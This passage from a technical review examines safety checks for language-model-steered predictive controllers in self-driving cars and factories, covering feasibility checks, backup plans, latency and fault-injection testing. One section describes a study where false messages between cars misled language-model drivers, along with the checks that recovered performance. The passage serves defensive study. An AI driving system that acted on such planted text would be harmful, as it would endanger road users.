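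This check adds almost no computation, because the controller has to solve the problem anyway. But the constraints as printed can let through a plan that overlaps another car. The solver can also miss a plan that exists, which rules out a good choice of lane, or, worse, return a plan that breaks a constraint. Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, control a robot arm with a solver that runs only one iteration per control step, so its plans can violate even the equations of motion. They therefore simulate the planned commands and check the constraints on the resulting motion. Any design that treats a solver's answer as a safety check could do the same, because the simulation takes little computation.

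Asking GPT-4 again would take roughly seven seconds, as estimated earlier, and a car at 30 m/s travels about 210 m in that time. On a three-lane road, software could test the other two lanes in less than a second and offer GPT-4 only those the controller can use safely.

Atsuta and colleagues also object that a bare "infeasible" does not help the language model make its request feasible, so the car can stay stuck while the model keeps proposing manoeuvres that fail.

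### How a feasible plan can lead to a dead end

A controller that finds a plan now may not find one at the next step. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 60 m away and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its controller plans only one second ahead, and its only constraint is that the car must not reach the obstacle within that second. The car holds its speed for two seconds and then brakes as hard as it can. After one second of braking, it is 4 m from the obstacle and still moving at 12 m/s, so the controller can no longer find a plan that meets the constraint.

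| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Does a one-second plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 | No |

The crash becomes unavoidable after 1.75 seconds, when the distance falls below 25 m. The optimiser still finds a plan at two seconds and reports a problem only at three, so a message to the language model at that point is too late to prevent the crash.

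A longer horizon would help here, but the standard remedy is a terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known, simple controller can meet all the constraints forever. The planner accepts only plans that end inside this set. In the example, the set contains every state in which the distance left is at least the stopping distance, v²/16. At one second, this rule forces the car to brake at 1.7 m/s² or more.

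With a suitable terminal set, the controller has recursive feasibility, meaning that if the problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step. This is because dropping the step the machine has just carried out from the old plan, and adding one step of the simple controller at the end, gives a plan that meets every constraint of the new problem.

The proof assumes that the machine moves as predicted, that the simple controller keeps the state inside the terminal set, and that the constraints stay the same. But an LLM-conditioned MPC can change its constraints whenever the language model gives a new answer. The old plan then shows only that the old problem still has a solution, not that the new one does. The software should therefore keep solving the old problem until it has found a plan for the new one, unless the new answer reports a danger that the old constraints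 don't cover.

The terminal set can also be hard to find. For one car and one obstacle it takes one line of algebra, but Fontanari and colleagues call such sets extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems in general. Engineers therefore use approximate sets, but the problem can still become infeasible with them. Softening the terminal constraint restores a solution but gives up the guarantee, because the machine may leave the set and never return.

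Fontanari and colleagues instead solve several problems in parallel, each requiring the arm to be inside the approximate set at a different step, and use the solution with the latest such step. If the controller finds no new solution before that step, the arm follows its old plan into the set and then a separate path to a standstill. In 500 simulated runs with a 2% safety margin around the set, 13.4% of the runs broke a constraint, and the emergency stop failed in 91% of the cases that needed it. With a 15% margin, these figures fell to 1.8% and 37%. Fontanari and colleagues also assumed that a computer could plan the stop within 5 milliseconds, which is not yet possible. An emergency manoeuvre therefore needs its own tests, starting from the difficult states in which the controller would use it.

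### Keeping a backup plan in store

A predictive safety filter applies the same idea to commands from any source. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that receives a proposed command u_L and solves

minimise ‖u_L − u_0‖, subject to the dynamics, the constraints and x_N ∈ S

where u_0 is the first command of a plan N steps long and S is the terminal safe set. If the proposed command is safe, the best u_0 equals u_L and the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the closest command that still leaves a way into the safe set.

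Every solution also contains a backup plan. Suppose N is 20 and the filter last found a full-length plan at step 100. If it finds none at step 105, it plans only the 15 steps left in the old plan. A solution exists because the old plan still leads into the safe set. If the filter still has no full-length plan at step 120, the simple controller takes over. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes a simpler version that applies a proposed command only if the next state would have a backup plan. Otherwise, it follows the plan from the previous step.

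Wabersich and Zeilinger designed the filter for reinforcement learning, but point out that it could also supervise a human driver. It could likewise check the output of an LLM-conditioned MPC, using constraints that the language model cannot edit. Bad weights or a bad lane choice would then make the car slow or uncomfortable, but the filter would still block unsafe commands. Keeping a machine safe is also generally easier than controlling it well.

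Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list safety filters among the usual sources of guarantees for learned controllers. They add that when the model of the machine is learned from data, the analysis has to include the model's error, either as a disturbance of limited size or as a probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger treat the error as a probability. Their filter tightens the constraints along the plan to allow for growing uncertainty, and it keeps the system safe with a chosen probability.

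Near a constraint, a filter can also make the command jump rapidly between what the driver wants and what the filter allows. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) adjusts the filter to reduce this. An unexpected disturbance can also push the machine into a state from which no safe plan exists. On a road, a car that cuts in could do the same. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the filter so that it can bring the system back from such a state.

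### Braking in lane

The problem that Wang and colleagues print has no terminal set, and they do not describe a stored backup plan. If every lane GPT-4 suggests is infeasible, the car stays in its lane and brakes with an acceleration of

a = −(v_e² − v_l²) / (2·(x_l − x_e − ε))

where v_e and v_l are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leader, x_e is the ego vehicle's position, x_l is the lowest estimate of the leader's position, and ε is a margin.

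For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, a leader at 20 m/s, a gap of 30 m and a margin of 5 m, the result is

a = −(900 − 400) / (2 · 25) = −10 m/s²

Tyres on a dry road allow about 8 m/s², so the car cannot brake that hard.

The number makes sense if the leader brakes equally hard from the same moment. At 10 m/s², the ego vehicle stops in 45 m and the leader in 20 m, and the 25 m difference equals the gap minus the margin. The formula also covers a leader that brakes more gently or keeps its speed, but not one that brakes harder or hits something and stops instantly. It also assumes that the ego vehicle's brakes respond instantly.

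The ego vehicle may avoid a crash even if it cannot brake at 10 m/s². If the leader holds 20 m/s, an ego vehicle braking at 8 m/s² closes 6.25 m of the gap before it matches the leader's speed. But if the leader also brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 4.5 m/s.

As printed, the formula can also make the car accelerate. If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and the leader at 25 m/s, with the same gap and margin, the result is +4.5 m/s². If the ego vehicle is faster than the leader but the gap is already smaller than the margin, the denominator is negative and the formula again gives a positive acceleration, towards the slower car. The code presumably prevents both cases.

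The fallback ignores the car behind. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that their ego vehicle tends to drive faster than the simulated traffic, but that stops being true once it brakes hard. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the driver behind takes one second to react before braking equally hard, the gap must be at least 30 m to avoid a collision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more conservative version would account for the car behind.

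If the fallback needs more grip than the road provides, the controller has started it too late. The controller can avoid this by accepting only plans that keep the fallback possible, even during ordinary driving. With 8 m/s² available, the formula gives a minimum gap of 36.25 m for these two speeds, including the margin. If every accepted plan keeps at least that gap, the controller can still use the fallback if the language model's next choice fails.

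The controller also has alternatives to braking when the solver runs out of time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three fallbacks: allow the solver many more iterations, continue with the rest of the previous plan, or follow a trajectory that stops inside the permitted driving area. More iterations help only if the car can safely wait. The previous plan is available immediately, but without a terminal safe set it may leave the car with no safe way to continue.

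### A problem between the old task and the new one

A lane change that is impossible now may become possible if the car first drops back a few metres, so Atsuta and colleagues' design tries to make GPT-4o's request feasible before refusing it.

Their controller assembles each planning problem from reusable blocks. A block can contain state variables, a motion model, cost terms and constraints, and combining blocks adds their costs and imposes all their constraints. The motorway version has six blocks: the car's own motion, keeping a lane, changing lane, holding a speed, following a car, and keeping a distance from one nearby vehicle. With two choices for steering, two for speed and up to six nearby vehicles, the blocks can form 28 problems. GPT-4o only commands a left lane change, a right lane change or neither, and a fixed rule picks the blocks. The language model therefore cannot leave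 out a distance constraint, which it could do if it wrote the problem itself.

When a new command arrives, the software checks whether the car can switch immediately. It takes the control inputs left over from the previous plan, simulates them from the current state and tests the result against the new task's constraints. If they pass, the new problem has a solution and the controller switches to it. The new problem may still have a solution even if they fail this quick test.

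In that case the controller solves an intermediate problem. It keeps the old task's constraints and minimises

J_old + J_new + ρ_g · max(0, g_new)² + ρ_h · ‖h_new‖

where J_old and J_new are the costs of the two tasks. A positive g_new means that the plan breaks one of the new task's limits, h_new measures how far the plan misses any exact requirement, and ρ_g and ρ_h set the penalties.

Suppose a lane change requires 15 m between the ego vehicle and a car in the left lane, and the ego vehicle is 9 m behind that car. The shortfall of 6 m adds a penalty of 36ρ_g. Dropping back 3 m cuts this to 9ρ_g, so the ego vehicle slows down while the old constraints still apply. With equal weights, the penalties for the two lane centres balance halfway between the lanes, so the ego vehicle moves sideways towards the marking as far as the old limits allow. The lane change begins once the quick test succeeds.

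A squared penalty is weak when the remaining gap is small. A gap of half a metre adds only 0.25ρ_g to the objective, and the other terms may keep the car from ever closing it. Atsuta and colleagues therefore allow at most 50 intermediate steps in a row, which is 2.5 seconds if the controller runs at the same 0.05-second step it uses for planning. After that, the controller returns to the old task and reports the rejection to GPT-4o.

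They argue that returning to the old task is always feasible because the intermediate problem has the same constraints. This handles constraints that change with the language model's reply well, but it covers only the switch between tasks. The plans look one second ahead and the blocks include no terminal safe set, so the old task itself can become infeasible if another car cuts in. Because the tests used MPPI, even the old constraints were not hard constraints.

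The full design kept every lane change safe in those tests, with or without a safety instruction in GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how much work the controller had to do in each case.

| GPT-4o's lane-change requests | With safety instruction | Without safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 133 | 158 |
| Safe at once | 124 | 96 |
| Needed the intermediate problem | 7 | 52 |
| Rejected | 2 | 10 |

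Without the instruction, 39% of GPT-4o's requests were unsafe, compared with 7% with it. It was the one-way version, in which the MPC carried out each request without a check, that made far more unsafe lane changes without the instruction. Even with the instruction, one lane change forced the car behind to slow down.

Atsuta and colleagues also removed the intermediate problem and kept the check, so GPT-4o received only an acceptance or a rejection. Rejections rose from 2 to 17, although only nine requests had needed help or failed in the full design. GPT-4o may have added to the count by repeating requests that the controller had already refused. The car also covered less distance on average. Atsuta and colleagues attribute this partly to deadlocks, but they do not report how many deadlocks or collisions occurred in this version. The results suggest that most of the unsafe requests needed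 only a small adjustment.

### Checking the decision before the controller receives it

SanDRA, the system by Lin and colleagues, tests each proposed action before any planner tries to carry it out. The language model ranks pairs of actions, and software calculates which states the car could reach while performing each pair.

The formulas give everyday words exact meanings. "Accelerate" means the acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² at every step, and "left lane" means the car eventually enters the left lane and stays there. The software then adds three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without a reason, and obey the speed limit. An action passes only if, at every step, some reachable state satisfies both the action and the rules.

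Lin and colleagues predict each vehicle's most likely path and also make a set-based prediction, which covers every position the vehicle could reach within assumed limits on its behaviour. These sets grow quickly, so in the simulated driving tests the set-based check covered only the next 1.6 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the most likely paths.

In one example, the ego vehicle approached a junction in a German town at 7.7 m/s, and the passenger had asked it to "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. The software rejected this because the car ahead was predicted to fill all the space the ego vehicle could reach after 2.4 seconds. It rejected the second choice, moving right at a steady speed, for a similar reason. The third choice, slowing down in the same lane, passed even the set-based check but failed when the software added the traffic rules,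 because the ego vehicle was already driving too fast to restore the legal distance without braking abruptly. SanDRA therefore switched to a fail-safe trajectory that brought the vehicle to a stop. The rules allow abrupt braking for such a trajectory.

Lin and colleagues first tested SanDRA on 800 recorded urban scenes. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's top three choices was safe in 99.8% of them. After fine-tuning, the first choice alone was safe in over 99%. The scenes were not very demanding, since the human drivers stayed in their lane in more than 98% of them. The recorded vehicles also could not react to the ego vehicle.

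The closed-loop tests in HighwayEnv are more informative. Lin and colleagues compared four versions of SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver that draws on a memory of earlier situations. They ran each method 30 times on each of three simulated motorways. The last two columns of the table give the results for the most crowded motorway, which has four lanes.

| Method | Runs without a collision, out of 90 | Steps with a fail-safe action | Mean distance in completed runs (m) |
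|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 | none available | 94.8 |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 72 | 6.8% | 93.7 |
| SanDRA, most likely paths and traffic rules | 89 | 25.0% | 68.4 |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 90 | 7.4% | 88.6 |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 90 | 26.9% | 70.1 |

Set-based prediction alone prevented every collision and reduced the distance driven only slightly. Adding the traffic rules made the ego vehicle comply with the safe-distance rule more often, but it covered 21% less distance on the crowded road. Much of the fail-safe braking happened at the start of a run, because many runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead.

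The perfect scores come from 90 runs of six seconds each, or nine minutes of driving in total. The fail-safe action may also have braked harder than a real car can. Lin and colleagues implemented it by lowering the target speed by 15 m/s in a simulator where the car's speed responds with a time constant of 0.6 seconds. If that response is the usual exponential one and the simulator does not cap it, the car starts braking at 15 / 0.6 = 25 m/s², about three times what a dry road allows. The reachability check assumed a more realistic limit of 6 m/s². Some of the improvement over DiLu may therefore come from the stronger braking rather than the reachability check.

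A second planner calculates fail-safe trajectories in parallel, each ending in a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as following the car ahead under a proven cruise controller. This formal guarantee is also conditional on the car starting from a safe state and other road users staying within the assumed limits. The version with most likely paths and traffic rules still crashed once, because no safe action was left.

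The check took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds for a small local model. Even checking all 12 combinations of actions took less time than the language model's answer. This suggests reversing the order, so that software first finds every safe action and the language model then chooses among them. The software would need to check the chosen action again, because the traffic moves while the model answers. Lin and colleagues tested neither this order nor a simple rule in place of the language model, so it is unclear how much GPT-4o's ranking contributed.

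### A simulation gate in a factory

A factory often has more time than a car to test a decision. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machines that pass a long sheet of flexible material, such as film for printed electronics, over rollers. If the tension is wrong, the sheet wrinkles or tears. A language model diagnoses poor performance and proposes new controller settings, and every proposal must pass a test in simulation before it is used on the machine.

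The simulation applies three tests. The motor torques and their rates of change must stay within limits, the overall performance must improve, and the worst error must stay below a threshold when the simulated machine's properties vary. If a proposal fails any test, the language model has to revise it.

A weakness of the improvement test is that it combines tension error in newtons, overshoot in per cent and settling time in seconds into the length of a single vector without scaling them first. The controller the system selected had an error of 0.38 N, an overshoot of 16.31% and a settling time of 1.62 seconds in simulation, so overshoot accounts for nearly all of that length. A proposal that doubled the tension error would still count as an improvement if it lowered the overshoot by 0.02 percentage points. Dividing each measure by its acceptable value before combining them would prevent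 this.

The "real" machine in the experiments was a second simulation with different properties. For example, its friction coefficient was 15, while the model behind the gate used 10. The same controller had an error of 0.38 N in the first simulation and 2.36 N in the second. Passing a simulation is therefore weak evidence when the simulation is inaccurate.

Repeated adjustments did reduce the tension error. It fell to 1.04 N after two approved changes, and in a second test with a sudden increase in speed, three changes reduced it from 1.67 to 0.29 N. An MPC baseline had errors of 1.62 and 1.01 N, but Li and colleagues do not describe adjusting it in a similar way. The adjusted controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, which applies a precomputed formula instead of making a new plan at each step, so the experiment is evidence about the gate and not about LLM-conditioned MPC. Even the evidence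 about the gate is limited, because Li and colleagues do not report how many proposals the gate rejected.

A full simulation takes too long to run each time the traffic changes, but a car's designers can apply the same check in advance to every combination of settings that the language model may choose.

### Choosing between the checks

| Check | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Time it adds |
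|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility, with the result reported to the model | The plan meets the constraints up to the horizon, or at all later steps with a terminal safe set | Accurate predictions and, for later steps, unchanged constraints | Almost none, but seconds for each new answer |
| Braking formula | A minimum gap to a leader that brakes no harder than the ego vehicle | Enough grip, no delay and no car close behind | Almost none |
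| Intermediate problem | The old limits apply until the new task is feasible | The old task stays feasible | Up to 50 control steps |
| Reachability check | A rejected action has no safe trajectory under the predictions (an accepted one may have none either), and a fail-safe trajectory exists | A safe start, and other traffic within the assumed limits | 0.033 seconds on average |
| Simulation gate | The change worked in the simulated cases | A simulation close to the real machine | At least one full simulation |

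These methods work at different stages, so a design can combine them. The simulation gate belongs in development, when there is plenty of time to run it. On the road, a reachability check can rule out many impossible actions, and an intermediate problem can prepare the car for an action that is not yet feasible.

The controller also needs a stored backup plan or a braking manoeuvre that is feasible at every moment, because any of the other checks may reject the choice. If the designers can include only one safeguard, it should be this one, because it protects the car whichever part of the system has failed, provided that the predictions it relies on are correct and the language model cannot change its limits.

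## Late and wrong answers from the language model

The checks described so far catch choices that the controller cannot carry out, but many bad answers are feasible. A reply can describe the road as it was three seconds ago, or describe the present road wrongly in the correct format, and the controller will follow it.

### How far the car travels before an answer arrives

Sha and colleagues measured an average of about 2.5 seconds per decision for LanguageMPC. A car at 30 m/s covers 75 m in that time. When a simple rule detects an emergency, GPT-3.5 skips predicting paths and masking vehicles, and chooses only the action and the weights. This takes under 1.5 seconds, in which the car covers less than 45 m. The table converts other published times into distances at the same speed, although MPCxLLM ran on a small model car that never drives that fast.

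| System | Time per answer (s) | Distance at 30 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| LanguageMPC | about 2.5 | 75 |
| LanguageMPC, emergency mode | under 1.5 | under 45 |
| VLM-CASE | 1.18 | 35 |
| MPCxLLM, compressed Qwen on a desktop graphics card | 0.91 | 27 |
| MPCxLLM, compressed Qwen on the car's computer | 5.52 | 166 |
| MPCxLLM, uncompressed Qwen on the car's computer | 30.48 | 914 |

Generating the answer takes most of this time, because language models produce text one token (a word fragment) at a time. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, the compressed Qwen generated 121 tokens at 22 per second on the car's computer, which accounts for almost all of the 5.52 seconds. LanguageMPC normally uses 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and its emergency mode saves time by using fewer than 1,500. VLM-CASE prompts its model for only four labels, without an explanation.

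A smaller model is also faster, but it may be much less accurate. The two-billion-parameter version of the VLM that Yang and colleagues use answers in 0.69 seconds, but without fine-tuning it got all four labels right for fewer than 9% of the test images.

Some designs need several steps to change the controller's settings. On the model car, the language model first uses a two-second record of the car's motion to judge whether the car is following the passenger's instructions, then chooses new settings in a second call. If each call takes 5.5 seconds, the new settings arrive about 13 seconds after the record began. In the TU Delft design, the passenger also has to read and confirm the change.

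*DrivingBench* (2026) tested general-purpose models on a real Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they reasoned. The models issued motion commands directly, without an MPC. The median time between a model's previous request and its next motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. With Astra, the car had travelled a median of about 4 m since the last camera image the model saw, which suggests walking pace or slower.

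### Running without waiting

The standard remedy for late answers is the two-speed arrangement described earlier, in which the layers run asynchronously. Du and Chan describe it in terms of networked control, where a controller and a machine exchange signals over an unreliable connection. They treat the language model's thinking time as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps the last value it received.

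When the language model runs asynchronously, the controller doesn't wait for it, but the settings can be much older than the time the model takes to answer. VLM-CASE takes a picture every 2 seconds and has an answer 1.18 seconds later. That answer stays in force until the next one arrives, by which time its picture is 3.18 seconds old. If snow comes into view just after a picture is taken, a car at 90 km/h may therefore drive another 80 m before the limits change.

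The tests by Yang and colleagues could not show the effect of this delay. Each scenario kept the same road surface and visibility throughout, so an answer that was three seconds old was still correct. A scenario in which the car drives from dry road onto snow would test the delay better.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, give timing rules that carry over to LLM-conditioned MPC. Their driving system has no MPC. A large video model summarises the recent past once a second on one graphics processor, while a small network on another plans a path every 0.1 seconds from live images and the latest summary. They require

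T_valid ≥ T_update + T_think and T_think ≤ T_update

where T_valid is how far ahead the summary must remain useful, T_update is the time between updates and T_think is the time needed to compute one. For VLM-CASE, the left-hand rule means that a label has to remain true for at least 3.18 seconds. The right-hand rule prevents requests from piling up, as they would if the model car requested new settings every 2 seconds but needed 5.52 seconds to compute them.

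Every answer should carry a timestamp showing when the camera took the picture. The arrival time is not enough, because the scene that the uncompressed Qwen describes is half a minute old by the time its answer arrives. Software can use the timestamp to discard answers that arrive out of order and to check whether the requested gap still exists.

Answers also need an expiry time. Without one, a lost connection could leave the label "dry" in force even after the car reaches a wet or icy mountain road. A label that allows shorter gaps should expire after a few seconds, while one that requires longer gaps can stay until there is good evidence against it.

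In *DrivingBench*, the car could be left standing still when a motion command expired, and the power steering turned the wheels only once the car rolled. A steering change from a standstill took a median of 4.0 seconds to be 90% complete, against 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. An MPC can avoid this delay by returning to cautious default settings and continuing to drive when a command expires.

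### Changing settings too often

Even correct answers can disturb the car if they change abruptly. If the target speed drops from 20 to 10 m/s in a single control step, the controller may brake as hard as its weights and limits allow. Software can instead limit the drop to 1.5 m/s per second, which spreads the change over nearly seven seconds. But a tighter friction limit for snow still has to take effect at once.

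Rapid switching between two settings can make a controller unstable even when it is stable under each one. Suppose V measures how far the car is from its intended motion, and V halves every second while the settings stay the same. Suppose also that a switch can multiply V by up to four, because the new settings penalize the same motion more heavily. If the language model switches every second, V can double every second and grow a thousandfold in ten seconds.

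The usual protection is a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time. If V shrinks at a rate r and a switch multiplies it by at most m, V still shrinks over time as long as the dwell time is longer than

ln(m) / r

In the example, m is 4 and r is ln 2 per second, so the dwell time must exceed two seconds. This is a worst-case bound, and faster switching will often be harmless.

For an MPC with a suitable terminal set and cost, the cost of the best plan can often serve as V. The permitted range of the weights then limits m. If no weight can change by more than a factor of four, the old plan's cost under the new weights is at most four times its previous cost, and the best new plan's cost is no higher. Narrower ranges therefore allow a shorter dwell time.

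This argument holds only if the constraints and targets stay the same. A car exactly at its old target speed has zero tracking cost, and no multiple of that equals the cost of missing a new target. New constraints can even leave the car with no feasible plan.

A dwell time must not delay the response to a warning, so a sensible rule lets the settings become more cautious at any moment but makes the controller wait before relaxing them. Each cycle then contains two switches but perhaps only one wait, so in the example the wait has to exceed four seconds.

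Du and Chan extend this kind of reasoning to wrong answers. They write the model's answer as the ideal value plus an error, and assume large errors are unlikely. If a small change in the settings causes only a small change in the command, a controller that tolerates disturbances will keep the machine within some distance of its intended motion. They call this a template rather than a theorem, and say the lack of stability proofs is the field's central open problem.

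The template suits weights and target speeds better than discrete choices. For example, masking a car changes only one entry from 1 to 0, but it can change the correct command from hard braking to no braking. Stability also does not guarantee safety, because a car that always stays within 2 m of its intended path can still enter the next lane.

### What stale commands did in simulation

Wang, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of delay by holding back their system's commands while the CARLA simulator kept running. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and traffic offences. It fell from 80.30 in the main test to 75.62 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.24 with 500 milliseconds and 11.32 with one second.

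Yet the same system drives well when its summary of the past is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old, because its fast network also receives the current images. Blocking those images lowered the driving score by 10.8 points and reduced the success rate in emergency-braking scenes from 88% to 62%.

This supports the two-layer design, as long as the controller always receives current positions and speeds from the sensors. The mask in LanguageMPC breaks that condition because it removes current data about cars that the language model earlier judged unimportant.

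Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, studied much shorter delays. They started from LMDrive, a language-guided driving agent that runs its model on every second 50-millisecond step and repeats the old command in between. They added a small network that can produce a new command at every step, and tested both ways of issuing commands on 32 short routes.

With a new command at every step, the agent completed 94.0% of the route on average, compared with 82.1% for the version that repeated commands, and red-light violations fell from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. But the overall driving score did not improve, and the version that repeated commands was run only once. The new agent also hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the original LMDrive, which completed much less of its routes.

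Even this test did not count all the computing time. The agent needed a median of 58 milliseconds for each 50-millisecond step, and the simulator waited for it. Many benchmarks pause in this way, so they can show whether a model makes good decisions but not whether it makes them in time. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, points out that both of its simulated benchmarks pause while the model computes, so slow computation does not affect the result. Atsuta and colleagues also paused the simulation while GPT-4o answered.

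*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a way to include the delay while keeping the simulation repeatable. The program converts the computing time into a number of simulation steps, skips that many decisions and holds the previous steering, throttle and brake commands in the meantime.

This method needs a small change for an LLM-conditioned MPC. The program should hold the old settings rather than the old command, since the controller keeps planning while the language model generates its answer. At 20 steps a second, an answer that takes 2.5 seconds should take effect 50 steps after the image it is based on. The program should draw the delays from measured times rather than fix them at the average, so that the test includes slow answers.

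### A false description at a motorway ramp

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe the clearest published case of a wrong input causing a crash. In their ramp-merging scene, the car first has to give way to an uncooperative driver, then join the main lane and accelerate. They gave GPT-4o-mini a written description for each phase and used the resulting weights in simulation.

One description was an instruction to put safety before progress and be ready to stop at any time. The other was meant for the moment after the merge. In it, the car had safely joined the lane, the path ahead was clear and there was no immediate risk of collision.

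When the researchers used the second set of weights from the start, the car collided with the other vehicle. With the cautious weights throughout, it merged safely but was slow to regain speed. When they switched descriptions at the right moment, the car handled both the merge and the return to speed well.

GPT-4o-mini had responded sensibly to a false statement. Its scores made the risk weight 121 times the speed weight for the cautious description and 32 times for the other description. The hand-tuned ratio is 45.

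The ratio was even lower, at 25 instead of 32, for "We are very late, please be quick", and the target speed was twice as high. The car still completed its merge in the easier scene with cooperative traffic, so passing a test in that scene is weak evidence that the weights are safe elsewhere.

The fixed penalty for plans with a collision probability above 5% did not prevent the crash, possibly because the penalty is the same at 6% as at 90%. If every sampled plan exceeds the threshold for the same length of time, all of them receive the same penalty, and only the soft risk weight steers MPPI towards the least dangerous one.

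The researchers suggest that a person or an image classifier could choose the right description for each phase. But a classifier that reports a completed merge two seconds early would recreate the conditions of the crash. The controller already has the car's position, so it could reject the "merged" settings until the car is in the main lane.

### Wording, language and choice of model

An accurate description can also lead to different decisions depending on its wording and on which model receives it. *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 on four everyday traffic situations, with 1,500 variations of each. The models received the descriptions in English, Chinese or French and chose an aggressive, neutral or conservative action.

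For merging onto a motorway, the aggressive option was to push in even if other traffic had to brake hard. In a statistical model that held the other factors constant, this choice was more likely with Chinese and French prompts than with English ones. The reported effects are 5.5 and 6.9 percentage points per standard deviation, but according to the paper, changing the language has about twice that effect, or roughly 11 and 14 points.

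GPT-4o was considerably more cautious than the other two models. The passenger's urgency, which ranged from none to needing a hospital, had a larger effect than the prompt language. Urgency is a legitimate reason to drive faster, but it also made the models' choices more likely to force other drivers to brake.

The effect of language varied by scenario. When the car had to decide whether to let another vehicle merge, choices were again more assertive in French, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about Chinese. When a pedestrian stood near a crossing, all three models nearly always chose to approach cautiously, whatever the language.

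These were single written choices with no simulated driving, so they do not show that French prompts would cause more collisions. An MPC with a hard distance constraint might block the forced merge anyway. But changing the model or translating the prompt does change the system's behaviour, so the system needs new tests after either change. In tests by Atsuta and colleagues, removing one safety instruction from GPT-4o's prompt had a similarly clear effect.

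### Misleading messages from other cars

Text can also reach the model from outside the vehicle. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) simulated four cars that describe their surroundings to each other in ordinary language, and then corrupted the messages. Language models drove the cars without an MPC through 32 difficult scenarios in CARLA.

| Messages between the cars | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions |
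|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55.94 | 72.1% | 0.51 |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | 55.7% | 1.04 |
| Late or outdated | 42.30 | 58.1% | 0.58 |
| Partly or wholly missing | 39.60 | 58.0% | 1.49 |
| False | 30.31 | 42.6% | 0.55 |
| False, with checks | 51.27 | 62.5% | 0.49 |

False messages gave a lower driving score than no cooperation, mainly because they kept cars from finishing their routes. They hardly changed the number of vehicle collisions, while missing messages caused far more collisions. A composite score alone would not show this difference.

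The checks compare each message with the receiving car's own view, the messages from other cars and the sender's previous message. They recovered most of the score lost to false content, but raised the score for late messages only from 42.30 to 46.26, perhaps because an outdated message was true when the sender wrote it and still sounds plausible. The simulator again waited for every model, so the time the checks took did not affect the driving.

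A model predictive controller steered by a language model should treat messages and text on road signs as evidence about the scene, never as instructions. Outside text can make the car more cautious, but the controller should not relax a limit in response to a claim that the road is clear unless the car's own sensors confirm it.

### Replacing the answer on purpose

A test in which the language model gives good answers measures the whole system at its best. To measure how much of the safety comes from the controller, the tester can disconnect the model and send the controller bad answers instead. The tester should rerun every scenario once for each kind of fault, with the same traffic and random seeds.

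| Substituted answer | Fault it imitates | What should respond |
|---|---|---|
| The worst value the interface allows | A confident misreading of the scene | Hard constraints or a safety filter |
| A random allowed value at each update | Erratic answers | The dwell time and limits on the rate of change |
| One value frozen for the whole run | An old answer that stays in force | The expiry time |
| Text in the wrong format | A malformed reply | The parser |
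| No answer | A timeout or lost connection | Default settings, then the backup plan |

For each run, the tester should record the minimum distance to other vehicles and which layer caught the fault. If no layer responded and the car still did not crash, the scenario was probably too easy to test that fault.

When the language model chooses from a short list of values, a simulator can easily find the worst one by trying them all. For the six scores in the TU Delft design, testers can start with the 64 combinations of lowest and highest scores. Giving speed a 10 and everything else a 1 makes the risk weight only 4.5 times the speed weight, about a seventh of the ratio that led to the ramp collision. The worst sequence of answers may be more dangerous than any single answer, so the test should also alternate between opposite extremes at every update.

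None of the LLM-conditioned MPC studies above reports the full set of substitutions, but several ran some of them. Yang and colleagues came closest. Their controller with fixed limits acts as if the VLM always answered "dry" with perfect visibility, the most dangerous answer available on snow. It failed in 21 of the 36 snow runs, all of which the full design completed, so the full design's success in those 21 runs depended on the VLM reading the road correctly.

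Sha and colleagues removed parts of GPT-3.5's output at junctions and roundabouts, which resembles the test with no answer, but they did not replace those parts with harmful ones. The instruction that falsely described the mobile robot's corridor as free of people was another partial test. It caused no collisions because collision avoidance was a hard constraint. At the motorway ramp, where collision risk was only a term in the cost function, a similar falsehood ended in a crash.

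Such tests also show how reliable the model has to be. An error every six minutes, as estimated earlier for VLM-CASE, means 10,000 misreadings of the road surface in a thousand hours of driving. Keeping crashes from this cause below one in that time requires that fewer than one misreading in 10,000 end in a crash. A tester can estimate that fraction by inserting a single wrong label at many moments. Real errors tend to come in clusters, since a VLM that misreads a road once will probably misread it again two seconds later, so the frozen value belongs in the test as well.

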